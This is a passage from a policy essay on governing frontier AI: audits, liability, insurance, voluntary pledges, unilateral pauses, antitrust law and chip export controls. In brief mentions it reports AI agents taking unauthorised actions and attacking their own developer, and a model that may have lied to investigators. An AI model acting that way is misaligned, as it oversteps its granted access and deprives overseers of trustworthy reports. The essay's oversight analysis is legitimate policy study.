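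California's November report recommends compulsory audits, but these would still need a new state law. On 1 December, Newsom said he planned an order to let agencies start administrative work on new AI safety bills before the legislature passes them, according to KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026). Starting early could save months if the bills pass, though it would waste some staff time if they fail.

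### Auditors inside the companies

An occasional audit may miss a lot at a company that changes its models every week. In *Send Them In*, Leicht proposes that a few outside evaluators work permanently inside each frontier developer. They would read its internal chat, search its logs, question its executives and investigate incidents. They would also know whom to call in government if something looked dangerous.

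Leicht favors using outsiders instead of officials, partly because the government is short of experts. Its departments are also fighting over who controls AI policy, so any experts it hired might end up in the losing department. Leicht adds that developers' staff already trust groups such as METR and would talk less freely to a government team. Leicht also dislikes having officials sit inside private companies, and sees third parties as a useful layer of separation between government and developers.

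METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic are the closest thing to a trial run of outside auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) ranks audits on four levels, from a time-limited system audit to continuous checking designed to withstand deception. It finds that even the best outside assessments so far lack features standard in older industries, such as auditors' extensive use of confidential information.

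This proposal could take effect within weeks because its first stage needs no law. The White House would tell developers that it wants the evaluators admitted, and Leicht expects companies preparing to go public to comply rather than sue. Leicht calls this "objectionable" but thinks it is the best trade available. The evaluators would have access only as long as the White House wanted, so a permanent right of access would still need a statute.

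Bank supervision shows that access alone is not enough. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Its supervisors had noticed many of the problems but were slow to make the bank fix them. Leicht's evaluators would have less power than bank supervisors, since only the government could order a company to do anything.

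There are also few people who can do these audits. Leicht thinks METR is closest to being able to do the whole job, with Apollo Research some way behind. *The Inspector* (thesythesis.ai) goes too far in arguing that independent oversight is impossible because auditing a frontier model takes the same skill as building one. METR produced a useful estimate of Anthropic's pace without building a frontier model. But auditors, like agencies, compete for staff with developers that pay more. Hadfield and Andrew Freedman, whose non-profit Fathom backed SB 813, argue in Fortune (2026) that the FRONTIER Act would create a market for verification that would attract engineers. This is plausible, but training enough of them could take longer than the shortest forecasts allow.

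### Who pays the auditor?

Under most of these laws and bills, a developer would choose and pay its own auditor. Weil (2026) objects in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that this gives auditors a financial reason to be lenient.

Something similar happened to credit rating agencies. Investors paid for ratings until the early 1970s, when the agencies began to charge the companies that issued the bonds. Issuers could then choose whichever agency gave them the best rating. In 2006, Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. It eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that received that rating that year, according to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

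Credit rating agencies had thousands of customers for ordinary corporate bond ratings, and those ratings proved much more reliable than the ones for mortgage securities. About a dozen banks arranged most of the mortgage deals, so losing one hurt an agency's income. AI auditing would be more like the mortgage market. An auditor with five frontier developers as equal clients would lose a fifth of its income if one left.

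*The Design and Business Models of Financial Ratings* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026) partly defends client-paid ratings. In its model, ratings that investors buy give the most information about a company's underlying condition. Ratings that the company buys also reflect how hard its insiders work, which gives the insiders a stronger reason to work hard. An auditor paid by an AI developer might similarly push the developer's safety team to do better. But an official deciding whether to shut down an AI model mainly needs accurate information, and client-paid ratings are worse at providing it.

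An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing how auditors are chosen and paid can make their reports more honest. Factories there hired their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment, in which some factories got randomly assigned auditors instead. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. False reports of compliance fell sharply, and the factories then polluted less. Judgements about catastrophic risk are much harder to recheck than pollution readings, but random assignment and a central fund would be easy to set up for five AI companies.

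California has adopted neither. SB 813 lets a verification organisation take market-rate fees from the company it assesses, as long as the fees don't depend on the result. AB 1405 bars auditors from seeking a job with a client during an audit, but they can apply as soon as it ends. An earlier version would also have barred them from taking a job with the client for twelve months afterwards.

These choices may be hard to reverse. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to issuers, but the final law replaced this with a study. Ten years later, two advisory committees at the Securities and Exchange Commission were still examining who should pay for ratings, according to the Progressive Policy Institute.

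AVERI, an auditing organisation, refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). In Europe, the AI Act provides for a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, appointed in June 2026, who can issue an alert that triggers the Commission's powers of investigation. AVERI has no such statutory backing and still depends on developers for access.

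### Damages as an incentive

Courts can act without licensing anyone. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent that harm now, even if no rule covers the danger. The Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) points out that this incentive grows automatically with the risk. The company also chooses the safeguards, and it often knows best which ones are cheap and effective.

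Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general did so on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says its protections for different age groups lead the industry. Such cases suit the courts fairly well because the victims are identifiable, the conversations are in writing, and the company can afford to pay.

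Since no company could pay for the worst catastrophes, liability gives it too little reason to prevent them. Suppose a precaution reduces the chance of a catastrophe by $d$, the catastrophe would cost $H$, and the company is worth $W$. The average benefit of the precaution is

$$dH \text{ to society, but only } d \times \min(H, W) \text{ to the company.}$$

If a company worth $1 trillion could cut the chance of a $20 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, doing so would be worth $20 billion to society but only $1 billion to the company. If the precaution cost $2 billion, a company that cared only about money would not take it.

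Victims also have to show who harmed them. If terrorists released an engineered virus, investigators might never learn whether an AI model had helped, let alone whose. Ball notes that even when victims sue and win, only about half the money reaches them, and the rest goes to lawyers and other costs.

A federal civil case takes roughly three years to reach trial. In the simple model, a case filed today has a 19% chance of reaching trial before transformative AI arrives if the median arrival is 15 months away, and a 66% chance if it is 60 months away. The threat of damages influences managers before trial, but only if they expect the verdict to matter when it comes. A company that expects to automate its own research by 2028 might reasonably doubt that the verdict will matter.

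Weil's main proposal for harms too large to pay for is to charge companies for near misses. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from AI* (Weil, 2024) would let courts award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, after smaller accidents that could have been catastrophes. In a simplified version, suppose some conduct has a chance $p$ of causing a catastrophe that costs $H$, and a chance $q$ of causing a smaller accident that leads to a lawsuit. The right award after the smaller accident is then

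$$D = \frac{pH}{q}.$$

If the chance of a $20 trillion catastrophe were 1 in 10,000 and the chance of the smaller accident were 1 in 10, the company would owe an extra $20 billion after the accident. It would therefore have a reason to avoid the risk even though it could never pay for the catastrophe.

The Hugging Face attack is arguably the kind of near miss Weil has in mind. But a jury would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen, and experts disagree enormously about such probabilities. The US Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the ordinary damages. If an attack did $10 million of damage, punitive damages would normally have to stay below $100 million. Weil's full proposal would need new legislation and probably a more permissive Supreme Court.

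In *The Limits of Liability*, which LawAI published in August 2024, Weil argues that liability makes companies take account of the risks they impose on other people, but accepts that it is much worse at getting anyone to pay for public goods, such as safety research that every developer could use.

### Making insurers take the risk

Weil proposes making developers buy liability insurance instead of relying on auditors paid by the companies they audit. An insurer would assess each developer and charge riskier ones a higher premium. An insurer that was too lenient would lose its own money, whereas a lenient auditor would mostly lose its reputation.

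Insurers might also pay for some public goods. LawAI gives the example of a homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant. This also protects the neighbours, but the homeowner has no financial reason to consider that benefit. A company that insures the whole neighbourhood does, because it saves money on every house. An insurer covering several AI developers would gain in the same way from safety research that the developers could share.

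So far, insurers seem keener to avoid AI than to supervise it. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have sought government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Another insurer, Mosaic, said people see the technology as too much of a "black box". If the law required insurance and nobody would sell it, developers would have to stop work, and legislators would face great pressure to lower the required amount. Such a shortage is a realistic worry. Ball recounts that in the 1980s, uncertainty about lawsuits left vaccine makers, day care providers and local governments struggling to buy insurance.

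Insurers can also misjudge the risk of a rare disaster, even when their own money is at stake. AIG sold protection on mortgage securities in the 2000s and collected fees for years, until its losses forced the government to rescue it in 2008. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, which LawAI published in October 2025, cites cybersecurity as a warning, because insurance has done little to make companies more secure.

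Compulsory insurance needs a statute. If a legislature acted as fast as California did on SB 53, and insurers had another six months to write policies, the requirement would take effect in about 18 months. The chance that 18 months is soon enough is 44% with the 15-month median and 81% with the 60-month median. Developers can buy insurance voluntarily before then, but the most reckless ones probably won't.

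### Using AI to check compliance

AI could also do much of the work of following and enforcing rules, such as searching logs for violations, comparing a company's conduct with its safety framework and drafting reports for officials. This approach, called automated compliance, might keep up with AI progress better than human inspectors because the checking would improve as models improved.

Some evidence suggests that AI can handle the volume. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records of about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). It took six days and about $400,000 in computing credits. A person reading one message a minute would need about 29 40-hour weeks for the messages alone.

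But speed did not make the findings reliable. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the report, called it a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. A version of the model the investigators used had taken part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that the model had lied to them. OpenAI had also donated the credits to run it. Using a rival's model would reduce both problems, but OpenAI would have to let that model read its confidential records. An auditor could instead run an openly available model on its own computers, though that model might be less capable.

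LawAI's *AI Will Automate Compliance* (January 2026) argues that strict rules will do less harm to innovation as AI makes compliance cheaper. It suggests a rule that takes effect only once AI can do the compliance work cheaply enough, so the rule would come into force sooner if AI progressed faster. However, nobody has yet shown that AI can reliably certify that a frontier developer complies with a safety law.

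Companies can use AI for compliance work today, and regulators could accept the results under many existing laws. The trigger would need legislation, though a short clause in a larger bill could be enough. Legislators would also have to decide who judges whether compliance has become cheap, since a cheap way to fill in forms does not show that a safety test works. An AI able to do all of a developer's compliance work might also be able to automate much of the developer's research, in which case the rule would begin too late. Legislators could guard against this by setting a date after which the duty applies regardless of cost.

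## Can AI companies restrain themselves before the law does?

AI companies can act faster than any legislature, because chief executives can halt a training run the day they decide to. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in the second half of 2026, while Congress was still discussing draft bills. That speed matters a lot to anyone who expects transformative AI within a year or two. But a company can end its restraint just as quickly, and competition gives it a reason to.

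### The record of promises

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a framework for severe risks before the next summit in February 2025. Each framework had to define how much risk was too much, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

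In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR counted 12 published frameworks. All the leading American developers had one, but xAI's was only a draft and didn't cover the models it was already building. xAI promised a final version within three months and took about six. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written frameworks before the summit, but Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs after it, so the promise probably changed what some companies did.

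It is much harder to tell whether companies kept the rest of the promise. In 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking it by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing details of its safety tests. Google, which had labelled the release experimental, said it was honouring the commitments. The signers had not appointed anyone to settle such a dispute.

Anthropic had made a stronger promise in 2023, to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund describe its main justification as a collective action problem, since the risk depends on what every frontier developer does. An executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions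 to avoid slowing development*.

The pledge had lasted 29 months. A critic in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* sees its removal as the end of an experiment in voluntary self-government. The critic wants Anthropic to stop building more powerful models, but thinks that stopping merely because of the old policy would have looked like self-sabotage. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Anthropic offered a conditional version of the pledge in a June 2026 report, in which it would pause only if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same.

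Anthropic then stopped training some unreleased models anyway, for several weeks that summer, after two security incidents, including one in which its Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet certain security criteria before returning to its old job, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The written promise was therefore a poor guide to what the company did, at least soon after a security incident.

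On 29 September 2026, the day Ted Cruz blocked Mark Warner's bill in the Senate, Donald Trump announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, which all signed it. The one-page accord calls for four layers of control, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists as internal controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight.

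Trump called the accord "morally binding", which in practice means it carries no penalties. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that it also refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as a success in itself. The Federal Trade Commission could still treat a broken promise as deceptive, but a one-page text gives the agency little to measure a company against.

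Six countries and ten companies signed another pledge, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the pledge sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, while Google and Meta did not. OpenAI learned from Hugging Face that its own agents had attacked the company, so shared alerts could help if companies send them.

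### Why competition breaks promises

Companies can agree on a promise quickly because they lose little until keeping it requires a sacrifice. Suppose two companies have each promised to hold back a powerful model until they have made it safer. The table gives each company's payoff on an invented scale, where higher is better.

| | B keeps its promise | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its promise** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
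| **A breaks it** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by breaking its promise whether B keeps its own (4 instead of 3) or breaks it (2 instead of 1). B faces the same choice, so both break their promises and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had kept them. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A law that took 2 points from any company that broke its promise would solve it, because each company would then do better by keeping its promise, whatever the other did.

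The companies might fear an accident enough to change the payoffs. If the danger cut the payoff for racing ahead alone from 4 to 2.5, each company would keep its promise as long as it expected the other to. They would need a way to check on each other, but not a penalty. Anthropic's conditional offer makes sense in this second game but would be naive in the first, where a company that agreed to a mutual pause would still want to cheat. Nobody outside the companies knows which game their leaders think they are playing, and the leaders may disagree.

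Rivals also meet repeatedly, so fear of retaliation can hold a promise together even in the first game. Suppose the companies collect these payoffs every period, and after one of them cheats, both race from the next period onwards. Let $\delta$ be the chance that transformative AI still hasn't arrived after another period. Keeping the promise is at least as good as cheating if

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \geq 4 + \frac{2\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad\text{which means}\quad \delta \geq \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

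In the simple model of arrival times described earlier, $\delta = 2^{-T/m}$, where $T is the number of months cheating goes unnoticed and $m$ is the median time to transformative AI in months. The promise therefore holds only if companies catch each other within that median time, which is 15 months on the shortest forecasts and 60 months at the outer edge of short timelines. If the payoff from cheating were 5 instead of 4, they would have only about 9 or 35 months. The model also leaves out the added benefit of reaching transformative AI first, which would make cheating more tempting. Short timelines therefore make promises less likely to hold and make embedded evaluators, who could notice cheating in weeks, more valuable.

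Amodei relies on another incentive, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks people who accept jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practices. This is plausible because frontier developers compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. But it works better for practices that recruits like, such as publishing safety research, than for a six-month delay that makes the company lose its lead. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by leading the race, Anthropic also pushes others to build superintelligence faster, which is not worth it if Anthropic's safety practices are still inadequate.

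### Amodei's plan to slow the frontier

Some companies now say that safer practices are not enough and that capabilities should also advance more slowly. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) made this case and proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, joint action by industry and democratic governments to control the pace, and coordination with China while keeping export controls.

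Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) outlines a law that would require developers to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit to outside testing, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and let the government hold back models that present an unacceptable risk, including models in internal use.

Under the speed limit, a company that finished a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and an agency could extend the wait. Officials could check this more easily than how much of the research AI did, though they would still have to decide which models are "significantly" more capable.

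Anthropic has taken some steps without waiting for a law. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the company has begun working with embedded evaluators and will try a 14-day version of the waiting period. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment (how reliably it pursues what its developers intend). In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

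*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much time these steps would gain. The last column adds a rough calculation of how much that time would help legislators. It uses the simple model with a 15-month median and a law that takes 13 months, the ordinary schedule for a California bill, and treats each delay as if the law came that much sooner.

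| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Chance that the law is in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 55% |
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days, for dangerous capabilities in general | Not given separately | 55% |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 57% |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 64 to 69% |

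The estimates are medians with wide uncertainty. The one for the longer wait is also generous, because it assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Lifland thinks the figure for the pretraining delay is slightly too low. It is so small mainly because staff can keep finding better methods during the delay, so the company can make up much of the lost time.

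Amodei and Lifland are measuring different losses. Releasing a product six weeks late could cost Anthropic a lot of money, even if it delays dangerous capabilities by only days. But if Lifland is right, Anthropic has given up much less than six weeks of its technical lead. The delay may still be worthwhile for the security work, but it is weak evidence that a company will slow its research when doing so would mean losing its lead.

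The two disagree much more about how long a slowdown has to last. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", and calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. Lifland thinks reducing the risks that far would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so it probably requires international coordination. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek a deal between countries.

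Lifland also prefers capping the computing power companies use for AI research to blocking individual models until they are safe enough. Officials can count chips more easily than they can judge whether a model is safe. But a cap would also slow harmless research and need adjusting as companies learned to do more with the same chips.

Knowing how long alignment will take would settle most of this dispute, but nobody knows. Anthropic's voluntary steps could matter a great deal if alignment takes a few more months, but if it takes ten years, no company can delay AI long enough by itself, however sincere it is.

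### OpenAI's proposed limit

Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Jakub Pachocki proposed shared limits in November. On 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman took up the idea. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate.

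Pachocki's suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has never seen. For each fragment of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next, then over $N$ fragments

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}.$$

A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. After pretraining, OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of the training data.

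Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*, puts OpenAI's loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Models began to solve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1. A limit based on perplexity would therefore have to separate models that differ by a few hundredths. Perplexity is still an attractive measure because it has tracked general ability for years, while ordinary benchmarks go out of date within months.

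Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own figures and several objections, summarised in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Each company measures loss on its own private code, so a score of 0.8 at one company may mean something quite different at another. An independent body could fix this by testing every model on the same secret text. It would have to keep the text out of all the companies' training data and adjust for models splitting text into fragments of different sizes.

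Kaplan's other objection is harder to answer. Perplexity measures a model after pretraining, but companies then improve it through reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. A limit on loss would have treated them as equally capable. Companies that reached the limit would also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks "may be a more dangerous path". Legal thresholds based on training compute have the same weakness.

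These objections apply to using perplexity alone, not to the idea of a limit. Companies could combine perplexity with tests of the finished model and a cap on the computing power they use for reinforcement learning, but each extra measure would give them something else to argue about. Somebody would also need to check compliance, and Altman and Brockman don't name an outside verifier in their essay. If each company measures itself, the two-company table applies again.

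In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting companies set the pace at all. Karpf was writing about Amodei, whose company was ahead in the race and preparing to go public. A slowdown can protect the leader from competitors, even if the leader sincerely wants it for safety. That is a good reason to distrust terms that leaders write themselves, but a weak reason to reject a slowdown, because the public might want one too.

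### What does competition law allow?

Competition law can prohibit rivals from agreeing to slow down together, for much the same reason that Karpf is suspicious of such agreements. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn an agreement between competitors to limit output without asking whether the competitors had a good reason. A company that loses money because of such an agreement can sue for three times its losses.

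The government has already sued an industry for agreeing to hold back a technology. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled that year. A court might well see AI companies' case differently, because they would be delaying a danger rather than a safety improvement. But a safety motive is not a reliable defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let an association of engineers ban competitive bidding, even though the association argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings.

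Companies can still do a lot within the law. Any company may pause by itself, since a decision made alone is not an agreement. Companies may also lobby together for a law that slows all of them, publish safety research and develop technical standards. Sharing warnings about a security flaw is usually lawful too. The riskiest step is a private deal on how long each company will wait or how capable its next model may be. A public offer to pause if rivals do is less risky, but regulators have sometimes treated an invitation to collude as unlawful even when nobody accepted it.

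The government can reduce the risk that an agreement between companies will break competition law. Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it intends to sue. A favourable answer gives them some reassurance, but it doesn't bind courts, and private parties can still sue. The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. It lets the president sponsor a voluntary agreement between companies if the agreement is necessary for national defence, and companies that follow the agreement have a defence against competition claims. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power for an agreement on medical supplies, about five months after the president declared the pandemic a national emergency.

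Five months would be fast enough to matter on almost any forecast. But the president has to want a slowdown, and Trump opposes controls on the technology. An unsympathetic administration could also threaten companies with competition law. In 2019 the Justice Department investigated four carmakers that had agreed with California to meet stricter emissions limits than the federal government wanted. It dropped the case months later, but AI companies might not want to risk the same. No court appears to have ruled on an agreement to slow AI for safety, so their lawyers can only guess how a court would treat one.

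### Should one company pause alone?

A company that pauses alone avoids the legal problem but may let its rivals overtake it. The blogger Scott Alexander criticises calls for such pauses in *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the view that companies worried about AI should stop building it whether or not anyone else does, and that their employees should quit. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the definition and summarises the argument in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*.

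*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander's first choice is a pause that everyone joins, including governments, and the second is a pause among the companies most concerned about safety. But Alexander thinks that probably neither will happen, so careful companies also need a plan for a race that continues. In this plan, which Alexander calls Plan C, they would build as large a lead as possible, then use it to do safety work just before less careful rivals caught up.

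A leading company might wait to slow down because safety work may be more useful near the end. Researchers would then have the dangerous system, or something close to it, to study, and more capable AI to help them. Slowing down for a month now gives them only a month of work on today's models with today's tools. If the company uses up its whole lead now and no competitor slows down too, it will have no lead left when safety work matters most.

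Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Plan C amounts to an openly nationalistic race, because in both cases people decide that they are the good side and therefore speed up. The danger is real, since rivals can't easily tell a company that is building a lead for safety from one that just wants to win. They will probably speed up in response to either, which would shrink the lead that the plan depends on.

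In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026), an AI safety researcher, thinks Alexander attacked the weakest kind of pause. Irving proposes that a company stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments too, and move the staff to alignment and product work. The company would define the pause to suit its own teams, then work with other companies and countries to improve the definition. It would resume training if others did not pause in response.

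A rough calculation shows how much this changes. Count everything in months of safety work done today. Let $v$ be the value of a month of lead saved for the end, after allowing for the chance that the company never actually uses it for safety. A solo pause of $k$ months gains $k$ months of work now but gives up $kv$ later. If $q$ is the chance that others join, and $B$ is the value of the mutual pause that follows, then pausing is worth trying when

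$$qB > (1-q)\,k\,(v-1).$$

Suppose a month at the end would be worth five months now if the company used it for safety, but there is only an even chance that it would, so $v = 2.5$. Suppose also that a mutual pause would be worth 24 months of work. To break even, a company that gave up a three-month lead would need about a 16% chance that others would join the pause. If it planned to resume after one month, it would need only about 6%.

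Irving's version is therefore much easier to justify, provided the company can resume. Investors and employees might resist stopping, and safety staff might resist starting again. The company would also have to judge whether a rival's vague announcement counted as joining the pause. Irving argues that agreements to pause only if others do are harder to reach than they look, because companies must promise to act on such ambiguous evidence. Irving's own plan has the same problem, but mistakes would be less serious, because a company that misreads its rivals might stay paused a few weeks too long, whereas one waiting for a perfect agreement might never pause.

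Nobody knows $q$. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate*, a fictional account of Anthropic stopping, prompted a debate about it. Its author argued in the comments that a real pause would have a huge impact, so it is far from obvious that worse companies would carry on. There is little evidence so far. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's first essay, and OpenAI later disclosed that it had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, at "a real competitive cost". But both companies were recovering from security incidents at the time, and nobody has tried a longer pause to see whether others would follow.

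Alexander's argument depends on $v$, which nobody knows either. If a company were certain to use its lead well, $v$ would be 5 in this example, and a company giving up three months would need a one-in-three chance that others would join. If $v$ were below 1, the company should pause now even if nobody joined. There is some reason to doubt that a company would use its lead well. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because its competitors were racing, and they would presumably be racing harder just before the end, when the lead would also be worth more money. But Anthropic's executives might see the danger more clearly by then.

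Mowshowitz accepts Alexander's point that a global pause probably won't happen and that much of the hope lies in coping well without one. But Mowshowitz doubts that every unilateral effort to stop makes that harder. A resignation that alarms the public, for example, could make the remaining staff take safety more seriously, or it could leave the company with fewer people who care about it.

The size of the lead limits what either plan can achieve. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of each other or 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Lifland is right that alignment needs many years, using a three-month lead to pause at the end would not be enough, and the main reason for one company to pause would be to persuade the others to pause too.

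## What can governments do other than regulate companies?

A government can cut off a foreign rival's supply of chips, privately pressure a company, take control of it, or negotiate with other governments, whereas a company that pauses can only hope that its rivals will follow. Most of these steps need no new law, so a president could begin them within days, although some would take years to have much effect.

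### Cutting off the chips

Frontier developers train their models on thousands of specialised chips at once. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that governments can monitor these large clusters more easily than data or algorithms. The United States has restricted exports of the best chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese developers could still rent them in data centres abroad.

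The Commerce Department moved to close this gap on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will use their chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, for one data centre or a linked group of them.

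An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, scores 15,824 on this measure, so the limit equals about 760 H100s, worth roughly $24 million at 2025 prices. Running at 40% of their top speed, these chips could train a model like DeepSeek-V3 in about four months, but would need more than ten years to reach $10^{26}$ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. A Chinese company could rent just under the limit from each of several unconnected operators, though that would help it more with small experiments than with one large training run.

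Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses remote access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is the worst case, since the department may grant some licences.

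The rule took effect the day the department published it, with 60 days for public comment afterwards. Export controls are exempt from most of the procedure that makes other federal rules take years. But the government can loosen them as fast as it can impose them. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended, with immediate effect, the presumption that the government would refuse licences to sell China Nvidia's H200, a more powerful chip than the H100.

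Smuggling weakens the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were as fast as an H100 and were in one place, they could complete a $10^{26}$-operation training run in about three weeks, but they were probably scattered among many buyers. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced a smuggling case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips.

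Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of such diversion. But on 3 December 2026 he told a Senate hearing that computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He also said Nvidia had complied with the controls, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by the company. The November rule is meant to make smuggling harder by requiring licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

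Chip controls slow Chinese developers but not American ones, so by themselves they give Congress no extra time. They widen the American lead, which the government could then keep or use to allow a slowdown at home.

### Asking in private

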